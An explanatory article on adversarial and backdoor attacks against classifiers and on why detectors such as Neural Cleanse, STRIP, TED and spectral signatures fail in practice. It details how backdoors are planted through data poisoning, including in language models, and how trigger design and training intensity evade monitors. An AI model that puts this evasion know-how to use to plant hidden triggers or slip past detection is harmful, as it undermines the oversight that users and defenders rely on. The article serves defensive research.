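# Why detectors of adversarial and backdoor attacks fail in practice, and attempts at one defence against both

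## Adversarial examples, backdoors and how a detector decides

An image classifier is a function f(x; θ) that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a label. In a neural network, θ is the set of weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss L, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels on a set of examples. The weights normally stay fixed after training, and prospective users judge the model by its accuracy on examples they held back from training.

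An attacker can make such a model fail with an adversarial example or a backdoor. An adversarial example is an input that the attacker changes slightly, after training, so that the model gets it wrong. A backdoor is a rule that the attacker plants in the model during training. The model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a sticker or a faint pattern, appears in the input, and then it gives the output the attacker chose. A detector scores an input, a training set or a whole model and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Most published work concerns images, though both attacks also exist for text and audio.

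### An attack on the input

Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, write the two attacks in one notation. For an adversarial example the attacker starts from an input x with true label y, leaves θ alone, and looks for the change r that does the most damage:

maximise L(x + r, y; θ) over r, subject to ‖r‖ₚ < ε

The bound ε limits the size of the change, and p determines how that size is measured. The bound applies to the change in any single pixel when p = ∞, to the Euclidean length of the whole change when p = 2, and to the number of changed pixels when p = 0.

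Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a change too faint to see can move the output a lot because many small effects add up. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results. If the attacker moves each of n values by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with n even though no value changes by more than ε. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with ε at 8/255 of the brightness range (a common setting in tests) the sum moves by about 96 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size has very little effect because its changes tend to cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough for the same method to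 work. A single step of this kind, with ε at a quarter of the pixel range, made one nonlinear network misclassify 89.4% of a set of handwritten digits.

That single step is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign for each pixel, and moves to x + ε·sign(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated, smaller steps and projects the result back into the allowed range after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and repeatedly reached similar losses. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD.

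*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest change that flips the label. For a linear classifier, this is the perpendicular from x to the decision boundary. For a neural network, the attack makes a linear approximation at the current point, steps to the approximation's boundary, and repeats until the label changes. The changes it found were about a fifth the size of FGSM's. The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) instead limits the number of pixels changed, altering only the few input features that push the output most strongly towards a chosen class. On handwritten digits, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, reached the chosen class 97% of the time while changing 4% of the features on average.

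### An attack on the weights

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who lacks the computing power to train a network. The user sends the specification to a contractor, receives a set of weights, and checks their accuracy on held-out data. A dishonest contractor wants a model that passes this check but misbehaves on inputs with a property only the contractor knows. Gu and colleagues built a road-sign model that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it had a special sticker on it. The model's accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%.

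In the notation of Niu and colleagues, poisoned training replaces the weights θ with θ′ such that

f(x; θ′) = y for a clean input, and f(Trigger(x); θ′) = l for a triggered one,

where l is the attacker's target label. To get there the attacker takes a small share of the training examples, swaps each pair (x, y) for (Trigger(x), l), and lets training run as usual. The network then learns the link between trigger and label as it would learn any other regularity in the data. Some attackers give each class its own wrong label instead of a single l.

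An attacker can plant a backdoor without running the training. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added around 50 poisoned images to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000, with no knowledge of the model or the other images. Their attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs for which the model gives the attacker's intended output, was above 90%.

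Triggers vary a good deal. BadNets uses a patch that overwrites a few pixels in a fixed place. Blend, one of the attacks of Chen and colleagues, mixes a whole second picture k faintly into the input x, giving αk + (1 − α)x. They used a cartoon of Hello Kitty, and later tests have kept it. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the picture slightly along a fixed, smooth warping field, without adding new content.

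Other attackers have made the planted rule more specific, mostly by adding correctly labelled counterexamples to the training data. WaNet already does this: some of its training images carry a random warp and keep their true label, so the network has to learn the one secret warp rather than respond to any warp. Nguyen and Tran's *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) uses a second network to generate a new trigger for every image, and training images that carry another image's trigger keep their true label. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the finished model gave the target label to 99% of images with their own trigger and correctly classified 88% of images with another image's trigger.

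Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, built a source-specific backdoor, which works only on inputs from chosen classes. To teach the model to ignore the trigger on other classes, they added "cover" images from those classes to the training data, with the trigger but correctly labelled. With 2.1% of the training data contaminated, the model assigned the target label to 97% of triggered images from the source class and 12% of those from other classes. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Kill Two Birds with One Stone!*, point out that the form of the trigger and the range of classes it works on are separate choices, so an attacker can combine different options for each. The SSDT (source-specific and dynamic trigger) attack, for example, uses a trigger that varies by input and works on only one class.

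Side by side, the two attacks look like this:

| | Adversarial example | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After training, on the input | During training, and again later to insert the trigger |
| What changes | x becomes x + r; θ stays fixed | θ becomes θ′; later, x becomes Trigger(x) |
| What the attacker wants | f(x + r; θ) ≠ y, with r small | f(Trigger(x); θ′) = l, and f(x; θ′) = y |
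| Where the weakness comes from | Ordinary, honest training | The attacker |
| Effort per input | Usually a fresh calculation | Often none: one trigger serves for many inputs |

Gu and colleagues described adversarial examples as "bugs in non-malicious models". They expected backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs were fixed, because networks are designed to recognise particular properties of an input and treat that input differently. But once a backdoored model is in use, an attacker can send it either a triggered input or an ordinary adversarial example, whichever is more convenient. This is Fu and colleagues' main argument for defending against both attacks at once. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal either vulnerability. The backdoored WaNet model for CIFAR-10 classified 94% of clean images correctly but sent more than 99% of triggered ones to the target label.

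### What a detector can inspect

*Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) sorts defences by the stage of a model's life at which they work. Detectors can therefore be sorted by what they inspect, which may be the training data, the trained model or a single query.

A training-data detector looks for poisoned examples and returns a cleaned dataset. Activation Clustering, for instance, takes all the training examples that share a label and splits their latent representations (the numbers a layer inside the network computes for an input, also called activations) into two clusters. If the clusters separate cleanly, one of them probably contains the poisoned examples. The Spectral method gives each example an outlier score based on the main directions in which its class's activations vary, and discards the highest-scoring fraction.

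A model detector classifies a whole network as backdoored or clean. Neural Cleanse was the first. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign that label to every clean image. A planted trigger shows up as one label with an abnormally small patch, and the method flags the model when an index of that abnormality exceeds 2.

An input detector runs beside the deployed model and judges each query as it arrives. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a firewall. STRIP, an early backdoor detector, superimposes other images on the query and checks how much the predictions vary. They vary widely for a harmless query, but a strong trigger tends to keep them at the target label, so STRIP flags queries whose predictions are unusually stable. Feature Squeezing, a detector for adversarial examples, transforms the query, for example by reducing the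 number of colour levels, and flags it if the prediction changes. Stable predictions are therefore a sign of attack in STRIP but a sign of a harmless query in Feature Squeezing, which helps explain why a backdoor detector can't be assumed to work on adversarial examples.

Only an input detector can catch an adversarial example, because the attack leaves the training data and the weights unchanged. A defender can in principle catch a backdoor in the training data, the weights or the inputs, but someone who downloads a model has no training data to inspect. Nguyen and Tran set training-time defences aside in both their papers for this reason. A single detector for both attacks therefore has to work on inputs at run time.

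### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector reduces whatever it inspects to a score s(x), where a higher score means the input x is more suspicious. It flags the input when s(x) > τ, where τ is the threshold.

TED++, an input detector by Le and colleagues, computes such a number using reference data, a small set of examples assumed to be harmless, which some papers call the trusted set. At each layer of the network, the method ranks the query by its closeness to reference examples of the class the model has predicted, and assigns the worst possible rank if the query is too far from all of them. Harmless inputs tend to produce sequences of ranks with a typical shape. Principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, is fitted to the sequences from the reference examples, so it rebuilds typical sequences more accurately than unusual ones. The score is the error in the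 rebuilt sequence.

The threshold comes from reference data too. The defender decides what share of harmless inputs the system can afford to flag, and places τ so that just that share of the reference data lies above it. Fu and colleagues give 1% to 5% as the usual range in real applications. Two rates then describe how the detector performs:

false positive rate = P(s(x) > τ, given that x is harmless)

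detection rate = P(s(x) > τ, given that x is an attack)

Some papers, including one by Fu and colleagues, call the false positive rate the false rejection rate. A defender can set this rate without having seen an attack, but the detection rate depends on which attack is used. Lowering the threshold τ catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs.

To compare detectors without choosing a single threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false positive rate for every value of τ and measure the area under the curve, called the AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

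Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of attacks at a low false positive rate. Suppose detector A scores 90% of attacks above every harmless input and the other 10% below every harmless input. Detector B gives all attacks the same score, which is higher than the scores of 90% of harmless inputs and lower than those of the other 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, detector A catches 90% of attacks and detector B catches none, because a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless inputs is above the score B gives to attacks. Le and colleagues report AUROC, whereas Fu and colleagues report detection rates at preset false positive rates, which are closer to what someone running a detector needs to know.

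### When attacks are rare

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how common attacks are, as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose a service handles a million inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 99 of the attacks, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs. Only about 1 in 100 of the day's 10,098 alarms is real.

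In general, with π for the share of inputs that are attacks, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate,

share of alarms that are real = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

Published tests give much better results than this because attacks make up so much of the test data. Fu and colleagues tested their detector against SSDT on 1,000 triggered images and 1,000 harmless ones. With that mix, a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would give 990 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 99% of alarms would be real. The only difference is that π is one half here instead of one in ten thousand.

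The alarm in the million-input service is still useful, because it raises the chance that an input is an attack from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. That would justify a second, more demanding check, but hardly an automatic refusal, which would turn away nearly 10,000 legitimate inputs a day. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. Measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of harmless test inputs. Fu and colleagues used 3,000 for their other backdoor tests. With that many, a detector with a 1 in 10,000 false positive rate would probably raise no false alarms, and one with three times that rate might well raise none either.

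How much this matters depends on what the detector inspects. Chen and colleagues hid 50 poisoned images among 600,000, or 1 in 12,000, which is rarer than the attacks in the example. A training-data detector with the same two rates would discard about 6,000 good images to remove nearly all of the poisoned ones, but losing 1% of a training set usually does little harm.

### From a high score to an attack

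A detector measures how unusual something is compared with its reference data, or how closely it fits a pattern seen in earlier attacks. The user concludes that a high score means an attack and, usually with less thought, that a low score means safety. Both conclusions depend on four premises, even when the detector's error rates looked excellent in testing.

1. The attack is of a known kind. The designer of a score builds it around some habit of the attacks known at the time. STRIP relies on a trigger that overrides everything else in the picture, and Neural Cleanse on one small pattern that works for every image. An attack without the habit need not raise the score.

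2. The attack leaves a visible trace, meaning one that is visible to the detector, whatever a human eye would make of it. The attack has to alter some quantity that the detector measures, by enough to carry the score past τ. Fu and colleagues hold that this must happen somewhere in the network, since an input that took the same path through the layers as a harmless one could not change the output. Tang and colleagues found a narrower version of the premise behind several earlier defences, which took it for granted that triggered images have representations clearly unlike those of normal images.

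3. The defender has clean reference data. Le and colleagues assume at least two harmless examples per class, and Fu and colleagues regard a small harmless set as mandatory for every existing detector that judges single inputs at run time. If the set contains attacks, the detector learns to treat them as normal.

4. Normal inputs look the same after deployment as before. A threshold that flags 1% of the reference data will flag 1% of harmless inputs in use only if both come from the same distribution. A difference between the inputs a detector was fitted on and those it meets in use is a distribution shift, and it can push harmless inputs over the threshold with no attacker anywhere near.

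## The premise that the attack is of a known kind

A designer can build knowledge of an attack into a detector in two ways. The more direct way is to collect attacks and harmless cases and train a classifier to tell them apart. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested one such detector, a meta-classifier, which judges whole models. They trained 100 language models, planted backdoors in half of them, and recorded simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the average and the maximum. They then trained a random forest (a vote among many small decision trees) to recognise backdoored models from these statistics. Some detectors of adversarial examples are also trained on attacks made in advance, and Fu and colleagues point out that this leaves them vulnerable to methods missing from the training set.

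The other way needs no examples, because the designer writes a test for a property that a trigger ought to have, as with Neural Cleanse and STRIP.

### Neural Cleanse and the small trigger

In a model without a backdoor, a picture of a dog has to change a lot before the model classifies it as a ship, and a single change that makes the model classify every picture as a ship has to be larger still. In a model with a backdoor, adding the trigger is enough, so the change needed is no larger than the trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, turned this difference into a test that needs only the model and some clean images.

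They write a candidate trigger as a pattern Δ, which holds colours, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applying the trigger to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

so a pixel keeps its colour where m is 0 and takes the pattern's colour where m is 1. The method then has three steps.

1. For one label t, find the m and Δ that minimise ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m| over the clean images. The first term is the classification error when t is the wanted answer, and |m| is the sum of the mask values. The search adjusts λ as it goes, so that more than 99% of the images still end up with label t.
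2. Repeat this for every label, which gives one mask size per label.
3. Look for a label whose mask is abnormally small. Take the median of the sizes, then the distance of each size from it, then the median of those distances. This last number is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. A label's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 1.4826 × MAD. The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a small mask whose index exceeds 2.

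Suppose a model with ten labels gives mask sizes of 95, 102, 98, 110, 105, 99, 101, 97, 104 and 20. The median is 100. The distances from it are 5, 2, 2, 10, 5, 1, 1, 3, 4 and 80, and their median is 3.5. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 5.19, so the index of the last label is 80/5.19, or about 15, and the method flags it. Now suppose the attacker used a large, faint trigger and the last mask size is 96. The median and the median distance are unchanged, but the last label's index is now about 0.8, so the method flags nothing even though the backdoor works as well as before.

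Such numbers are quite realistic. Blend, the attack that mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image, amounts to a mask value of 0.1 at every pixel when the attacker uses the strength that Fu and colleagues chose. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the mask adds up to about 102. (The search may still find a smaller mask that sets off the same backdoor, in which case the label would stand out after all.)

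Wang and colleagues looked for this limit themselves. In their main tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3 and all the clean ones had an index below 2. They then enlarged the trigger, a white square, in a traffic-sign model with 32 × 32 images. Once the square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, the mask for the target label was no smaller than the masks for other labels. The largest trigger they could detect covered 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, where even the masks for labels without a backdoor have to be large.

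The outlier test also relies on most labels being clean. If five of the ten masks in the example had a size of 20, the median would drop to 57.5 and those five labels would each have an index of only 0.7. In practice the method worked with up to 3 backdoored labels out of 10 for digits and 8 out of 43 for traffic signs.

Other model detectors also miss some kinds of attack. *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 defences on 14 attacks, and every defence failed on at least one. All 12 stopped BadNets, which adds a sticker-like patch to the picture. On SIG, which overlays the picture with a fence-like pattern, Neural Cleanse and the two other model detectors in the comparison failed, while defences of other types succeeded.

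### STRIP and the trigger that works on anything

The size of the trigger matters much less to STRIP. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, built their test around a different property, namely that the trigger works on any image whatever. The detector blends the query with N reference images, one at a time. If yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to label i for the n-th blend, the score is the average entropy

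H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one label and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. If a 3 is laid over a handwritten 8, the model usually spreads its probability over several labels. If the 8 carries a trigger for the label 7, the model puts most of its probability on 7, whatever digit is laid over it. The defender therefore treats an image as suspicious if its entropy is below a threshold, and sets that threshold by fitting a normal distribution to the entropies of harmless images.

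On CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 0.5%, STRIP missed none of 2,000 images carrying a small trigger. It also detected the Hello Kitty trigger, which was spread over the whole image, but the margin was small. The lowest entropy among harmless images was 0.0035, and the highest among triggered images was 0.0024.

A source-specific backdoor lacks the property STRIP depends on. Its trigger works only in combination with features of the source class, and blending weakens those features. If the source class is cats, for example, a ship laid over a triggered cat image obscures part of the cat, and the predictions vary as they would for a clean image. Gao and colleagues said that such backdoors were outside the attacks they set out to stop, but they tested one anyway, with seven source classes out of ten. The entropies of triggered and clean images differed, but they concluded that a defender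 with no triggered examples for comparison would probably not be able to use the difference.

In *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed an attack, SSDT, to defeat all the input detectors then in use. Its trigger varies by input and works only on inputs from one class. With thresholds set for a false positive rate of 5%, STRIP caught 0.5% of SSDT inputs on both handwritten digits and traffic signs, and none on CIFAR-10. Flagging inputs at random at the same rate would have caught 5%. Mo and colleagues then made detection easier by blending queries only with images from the source class, which a real defender couldn't know. STRIP still failed, because a trigger made for one image does not work on another.

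Beatrix, a detector that examines correlations among activations, did better, catching 82.5% to 100% of the same inputs. But it also flagged many images that carried a trigger but did not belong to the source class: 47% of them on CIFAR-10 and 63% on traffic signs. These were false alarms, because such images do not activate the backdoor.

Mo and colleagues' own detector, TED, caught all the SSDT inputs on all three datasets, with false positive rates of about 5% on ordinary images. Like its successor TED++, it tracks a query's ranks from layer to layer, in this case the rank of the nearest reference example from the predicted class. For an ordinary image of a cat, another cat should be close by at every layer. If a cat image contains the trigger and the model labels it "ship", it still starts out among the cats, so the nearest ship ranks poorly in the early layers and well only near the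 end.

TED assumes nothing about what the trigger looks like, but it does make an assumption about the route that a triggered input takes through the network. Attackers can plant backdoors that distort this route, so *TED-LaST* (2025) offers a modified version. TED is also not the best choice for every attack it covers. On CIFAR-10, it caught 91.6% of inputs from Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack, while Beatrix, which was tailored to that attack, caught 99%.

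### Detectors on attacks they were not built for

Most of the evidence on how TED handles unfamiliar attacks comes from Fu and colleagues, who had an interest in the outcome because they were comparing TED with their own detector, UniGuard. They also tested two detectors of adversarial examples, NIC and ContraNet. For most of the tests they set a false positive rate of 1%, which is stricter than the 5% in Mo and colleagues' main comparison or the 10% at which NIC's developers normally reported results.

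NIC attaches a small classifier to each intermediate layer and looks for layers whose labels disagree. Earlier work had shown that it also catches one kind of backdoor, the Trojan Attack, so it seemed a candidate for covering both threats. But at a 1% false positive rate, it caught only 38% of inputs from BadNets, which is about the simplest backdoor. In the Trojan Attack, the attacker computes the trigger from the model's weights, much as one computes an adversarial example, and Fu and colleagues suggest that this is why NIC caught it. Some of the shortfall on BadNets could also come from the code, since NIC's original program did not run and Fu and colleagues had to rebuild it.

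TED failed in the other direction, catching 51.5% of adversarial examples made with FGSM, the single-step attack. Among backdoors, it did well on BadNets, WaNet and SSDT, but it caught only 49.2% of Blend inputs and 55.7% of inputs from ISSBA, an attack that hides a different invisible pattern in each image. Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 5% increased the last two figures only to 52.0% and 59.7%. Catching half of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate is far better than chance, but it gives little protection against an attacker who can try again. If half of the attacks are detected and the outcomes are independent, an attacker who sends three inputs gets at least one through about seven times in eight.

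Blend is a much older and simpler attack than SSDT. Mo and colleagues had omitted fixed triggers that work on every class from their results because detectors already handled them so well. That reasoning was reasonable for detectors designed for those triggers, but it evidently didn't apply to TED.

The two detectors of adversarial examples were uneven even within their own field. ContraNet uses a generative network to redraw the image so that it fits the predicted label, and raises an alarm if the result looks too unlike the original. These are the shares of adversarial examples that each detector caught on CIFAR-10:

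| Attack | ContraNet, 1% false positives | ContraNet, 5% false positives | NIC, 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.3% | 98.4% | 96.3% |
| FGSM | 47.9% | 72.1% | 34.9% |
| DeepFool | 22.9% | 46.5% | 39.9% |
| JSMA | 18.1% | 49.2% | 10.2% |
| Boundary | 23.0% | 52.7% | 3.5% |

The boundary attack needs only the model's outputs, not its weights. It is slow to run, so its row is based on fewer than 200 examples. Both detectors look excellent when tested only on PGD. PGD may be easier to detect because it keeps increasing the model's error for a set number of steps, whereas DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes.

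### The same trigger with different training

In the examples so far, the attacker had to choose a different kind of attack to get past the detector. Yan and colleagues kept the same attack and changed only how intensively the model trains on the poisoned data. They tested their meta-classifier and two text detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, which search for a word or phrase that makes the model assign clean texts a target label. This is roughly what Neural Cleanse does for images.

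On a standard benchmark from the TrojAI competition, PICCOLO identified 81% of the backdoored models and the other two 69% each. Yan and colleagues then planted backdoors of their own in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, for two tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews and recognising hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained each backdoor in three ways:

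- Moderate training, close to the benchmark's defaults, poisoned 3% of the data and stopped once the attack success rate reached 70%.
- Conservative training poisoned 0.5%, halved the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and stopped at the same point.
- Aggressive training poisoned 3%, used five times the moderate learning rate, and carried on for 200 passes through the data.

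The 18 comparisons covered two tasks, three triggers and three detectors. Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of them. In the worst case, on hate speech, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

The detectors failed for different reasons. After conservative training, the search could still reach the trigger, but the loss there was too high to identify it as one. It was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 in a moderately trained model, because training had stopped before the model learned the rule thoroughly. After aggressive training, the model responded to the exact trigger and to almost nothing near it, so the search had no gradient to follow. Aggressive training also moved the weights far from those of any model used to train the meta-classifier.

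The study covers one model and simple classification, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems. Yan and colleagues suggest also giving the meta-classifier examples of models trained at other intensities. That should help against these particular settings, but it only lengthens the list of known attacks.

A text detector can depend on a literal list, such as the vocabulary it searches for triggers. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares methods for recovering triggers from language models, but has no PICCOLO result for the test trigger "mb" because that token was not in the vocabulary PICCOLO searches.

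### What researchers test defences on

Narrow tests like TrojAI's are common. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how 183 backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025 were tested. Over 73% were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. BadNets and Blend, both from 2017, were the most common attacks, and none of the five most common was newer than 2021. Most triggers were visible, and most attacks gave the poisoned examples false labels, which a careful look at the data might reveal. Researchers seldom tried clean-label attacks, which alter the images but keep their correct labels. For about 58% of the defences, researchers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Only about 5% of the papers used a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the rate in Yan and colleagues' conservative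 training.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences, five attacks, four network architectures and three datasets. The results show how often the attack still works after the defence and how accurate the model remains on clean images. They are not detection rates, because most of these defences clean the data or repair the model instead of raising an alarm.

On MNIST, the choice of attack among BadNets, Blend and WaNet made little difference. Two of the defences, NAD and PDB, reduced the attack success rate to between 10% and 18% and kept accuracy above 90%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs, the same two defences reduced the success rate of simpler triggers to 1% or less. But the defences that best suppressed Narcissus, a clean-label attack, including MetaSift, did so by reducing the model's accuracy to single digits. These results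 gave little indication that MetaSift would be the only defence to work on ImageNet-1K, where it held the attack success rate to at most 1% with accuracy between 66% and 80%.

The model's architecture also mattered. The defence Trap and Replace cut the attack success rate on CIFAR-100 to about 7% in a DenseNet, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% in a vision transformer. Another defence, based on clustering the training data, left BadNets with a success rate of 93.8%. Abad and colleagues take this as a warning against assuming that a defence that works against hard attacks will also work against easy ones. That assumption also proved wrong when TED was tested against Blend.

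### Combining narrow detectors

If each detector covers some attacks, a defender could run several at once and raise an alarm when any of them does. Abad and colleagues recommend something similar, pairing general defences with application-specific ones. In the results above, STRIP caught the Hello Kitty trigger and TED caught SSDT, so the two together should catch both, if they perform as well outside the tests.

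The cost is in false positives. If k detectors each flag a share f of harmless inputs, and their mistakes are independent, then together they flag

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

of harmless inputs. Five detectors at 1% each come to 4.9%, and five at 5% each come to 22.6%. If the detectors tend to make their mistakes on the same odd inputs, the total is lower, but it can't fall below the rate of the worst single detector. In the service with a million inputs and 100 attacks a day, five independent detectors at 1% would produce about 49,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. Even if they caught every attack, only about 1 alarm in 500 would be real.

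The defender can hold the total false positive rate at 1% by setting a stricter threshold for each of the five detectors, so that each has a rate of about 0.2%. But detectors with stricter thresholds miss more attacks, sometimes many more. ContraNet's detection rate for JSMA fell from 49% to 18% when its false positive rate went from 5% to 1%. The defender also can't loosen only the relevant detector's threshold, because, as Fu and colleagues note, the defender doesn't know which type of attack is coming. Requiring two detectors to agree before raising an alarm would reduce false positives, but it would catch only the attacks that both detect.

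Combining detectors also requires that an attack which violates one detector's assumptions still satisfy another's. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Isolate Trigger* that this was true of the first evasive attacks but not of later ones. Detectors were designed for a trigger that is small, occurs once, and is separate from the features by which the model recognises the original class. Attackers had chosen such triggers largely because they made training easy, and a backdoor doesn't need any of the three properties. The first evasive attacks dropped one property at a time, so a combination of defences could still detect them. Two later attacks, CASSOCK and HCB, use triggers that overlap with the features of the original class or occur naturally alongside them. The class features then mask the trigger when STRIP blends images, and Neural Cleanse, run on a face-recognition model, tends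 to reconstruct the target person's face instead of the trigger.

Sun and colleagues' own method looks for changes that drive an image away from its original class, without aiming at any target class, and then filters out the ordinary features of the original class. They report that it withstood six attacks, including CASSOCK and HCB, on digits, faces and traffic signs. But the filter relies on the assumption that the model learned the trigger in far fewer passes through the data than it needed for ordinary features, and an attacker who controls the training can choose how long to train.

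## The premise that an attack must leave a visible trace

A detector could cope with unfamiliar attacks if every attack had to change something that the detector measures. Many designers look for that change in the network's latent representations. They reason, as in TED, that a picture of a cat that the model labels "ship" can't follow the same path through the layers as a picture of a real ship, so its activations should reveal the attack. *GraphRectify* (2026), a method for transferring detectors from one network to another, also starts from the idea that activations contain useful signals that the model's final confidence does not.

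This argument supports the weak claim that attacked inputs differ in some way from normal ones. Detection requires the much stronger claim that the statistic a detector measures reveals the difference even when the attacker tries to hide it.

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) studies backdoors in language models that reason in activations instead of words. It proves that if the backdoor ever works and the model ever gets a clean input right, some direction in the latent space separates a triggered input from a clean one, though the proof guarantees this for only one such pair. In the experiments, a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) separated triggered from clean inputs perfectly, and two attempts to hide the backdoor did not change this. But the probe learned from examples already labelled as triggered or clean, and a defender who has such examples has already found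 the attack.

### Two statistics

Without examples of the attack, the defender has to choose a statistic in advance. For single inputs, a common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) used in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Let h(x) be the activations of one layer for an input x. From N training examples, the defender computes the mean μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix for all classes,

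Σ = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{i in c} (h(xᵢ) − μ_c)(h(xᵢ) − μ_c)ᵀ

where the two sums run over the classes and over the examples in each class. The score of a query is its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

s(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal examples vary little. Lee and colleagues combined the scores from several layers, using weights fitted to examples of attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC for one network was between 0.916 and 0.999 on four standard attacks, none of which was designed to evade the detector. When they fitted the weights to FGSM alone, the AUROC for DeepFool dropped from 0.916 to 0.781.

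Spectral signatures serve to clean training data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, first train a network on the suspect data. Then, for each label, they subtract the mean h̄ from the representations of all examples with that label and stack the results as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's top right singular vector v is the direction in which the examples vary most. Each example's score is its squared projection on that direction:

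sᵢ = ((h(xᵢ) − h̄) · v)²

If the defender believes that at most ε examples per label are poisoned, the method discards the 1.5ε with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

The method relies on the network amplifying the trigger, because the trigger is strong evidence for the target label. When Tran and colleagues added planes with a trigger to the "bird" class, the length of the mean representation hardly changed, but the largest singular value rose from 1,194 to 1,613. The same test on raw pixels found nothing.

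They also proved when the method must work. Let ε now be the poisoned share of a class, and let both the clean and the poisoned examples have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. If the distance d between the two groups' means satisfies

d² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then some threshold along v puts fewer than a share ε of either group on the wrong side. With 10% of the class poisoned, d has to be at least 7.7σ. With 1% poisoned, it has to be at least 24.5σ. The method can succeed at smaller distances, but without the guarantee, so an attacker has good reason to poison few examples and to keep the two means close.

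Spectral signatures are still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of program code. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the projection without squaring it and flags only examples far above the mean. The sign of the singular vector then matters, because v and −v are equally valid and the wrong choice would put the poisoned examples far below the mean.

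### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and an attacker has poisoned 10 of the 100 training examples labelled "dog". The clean examples are centred on (0, 0) and the poisoned ones on (8, 0), and both groups have a variance of 1 in each direction. The mean of the whole class is (0.8, 0). Its vertical variance is 1, but its horizontal variance is

1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 8² = 6.76

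so v is horizontal. A typical clean example scores 0.8² = 0.64 and a typical poisoned one 7.2² = 51.8. The two groups are easy to tell apart.

Now suppose that dogs vary a lot in some harmless respect, such as pose, which gives both groups a horizontal variance of 25. The poisoned examples are centred on (0, 4). The vertical variance of the class is 1 + 0.09 × 16 = 2.44, far below 25, so v is still horizontal. The groups are identical in that direction, so the spectral score does no better than chance and the strong claim is false. The weak claim is still true, because a line at height 2 puts about 98% of each group on the correct side if the groups follow normal distributions.

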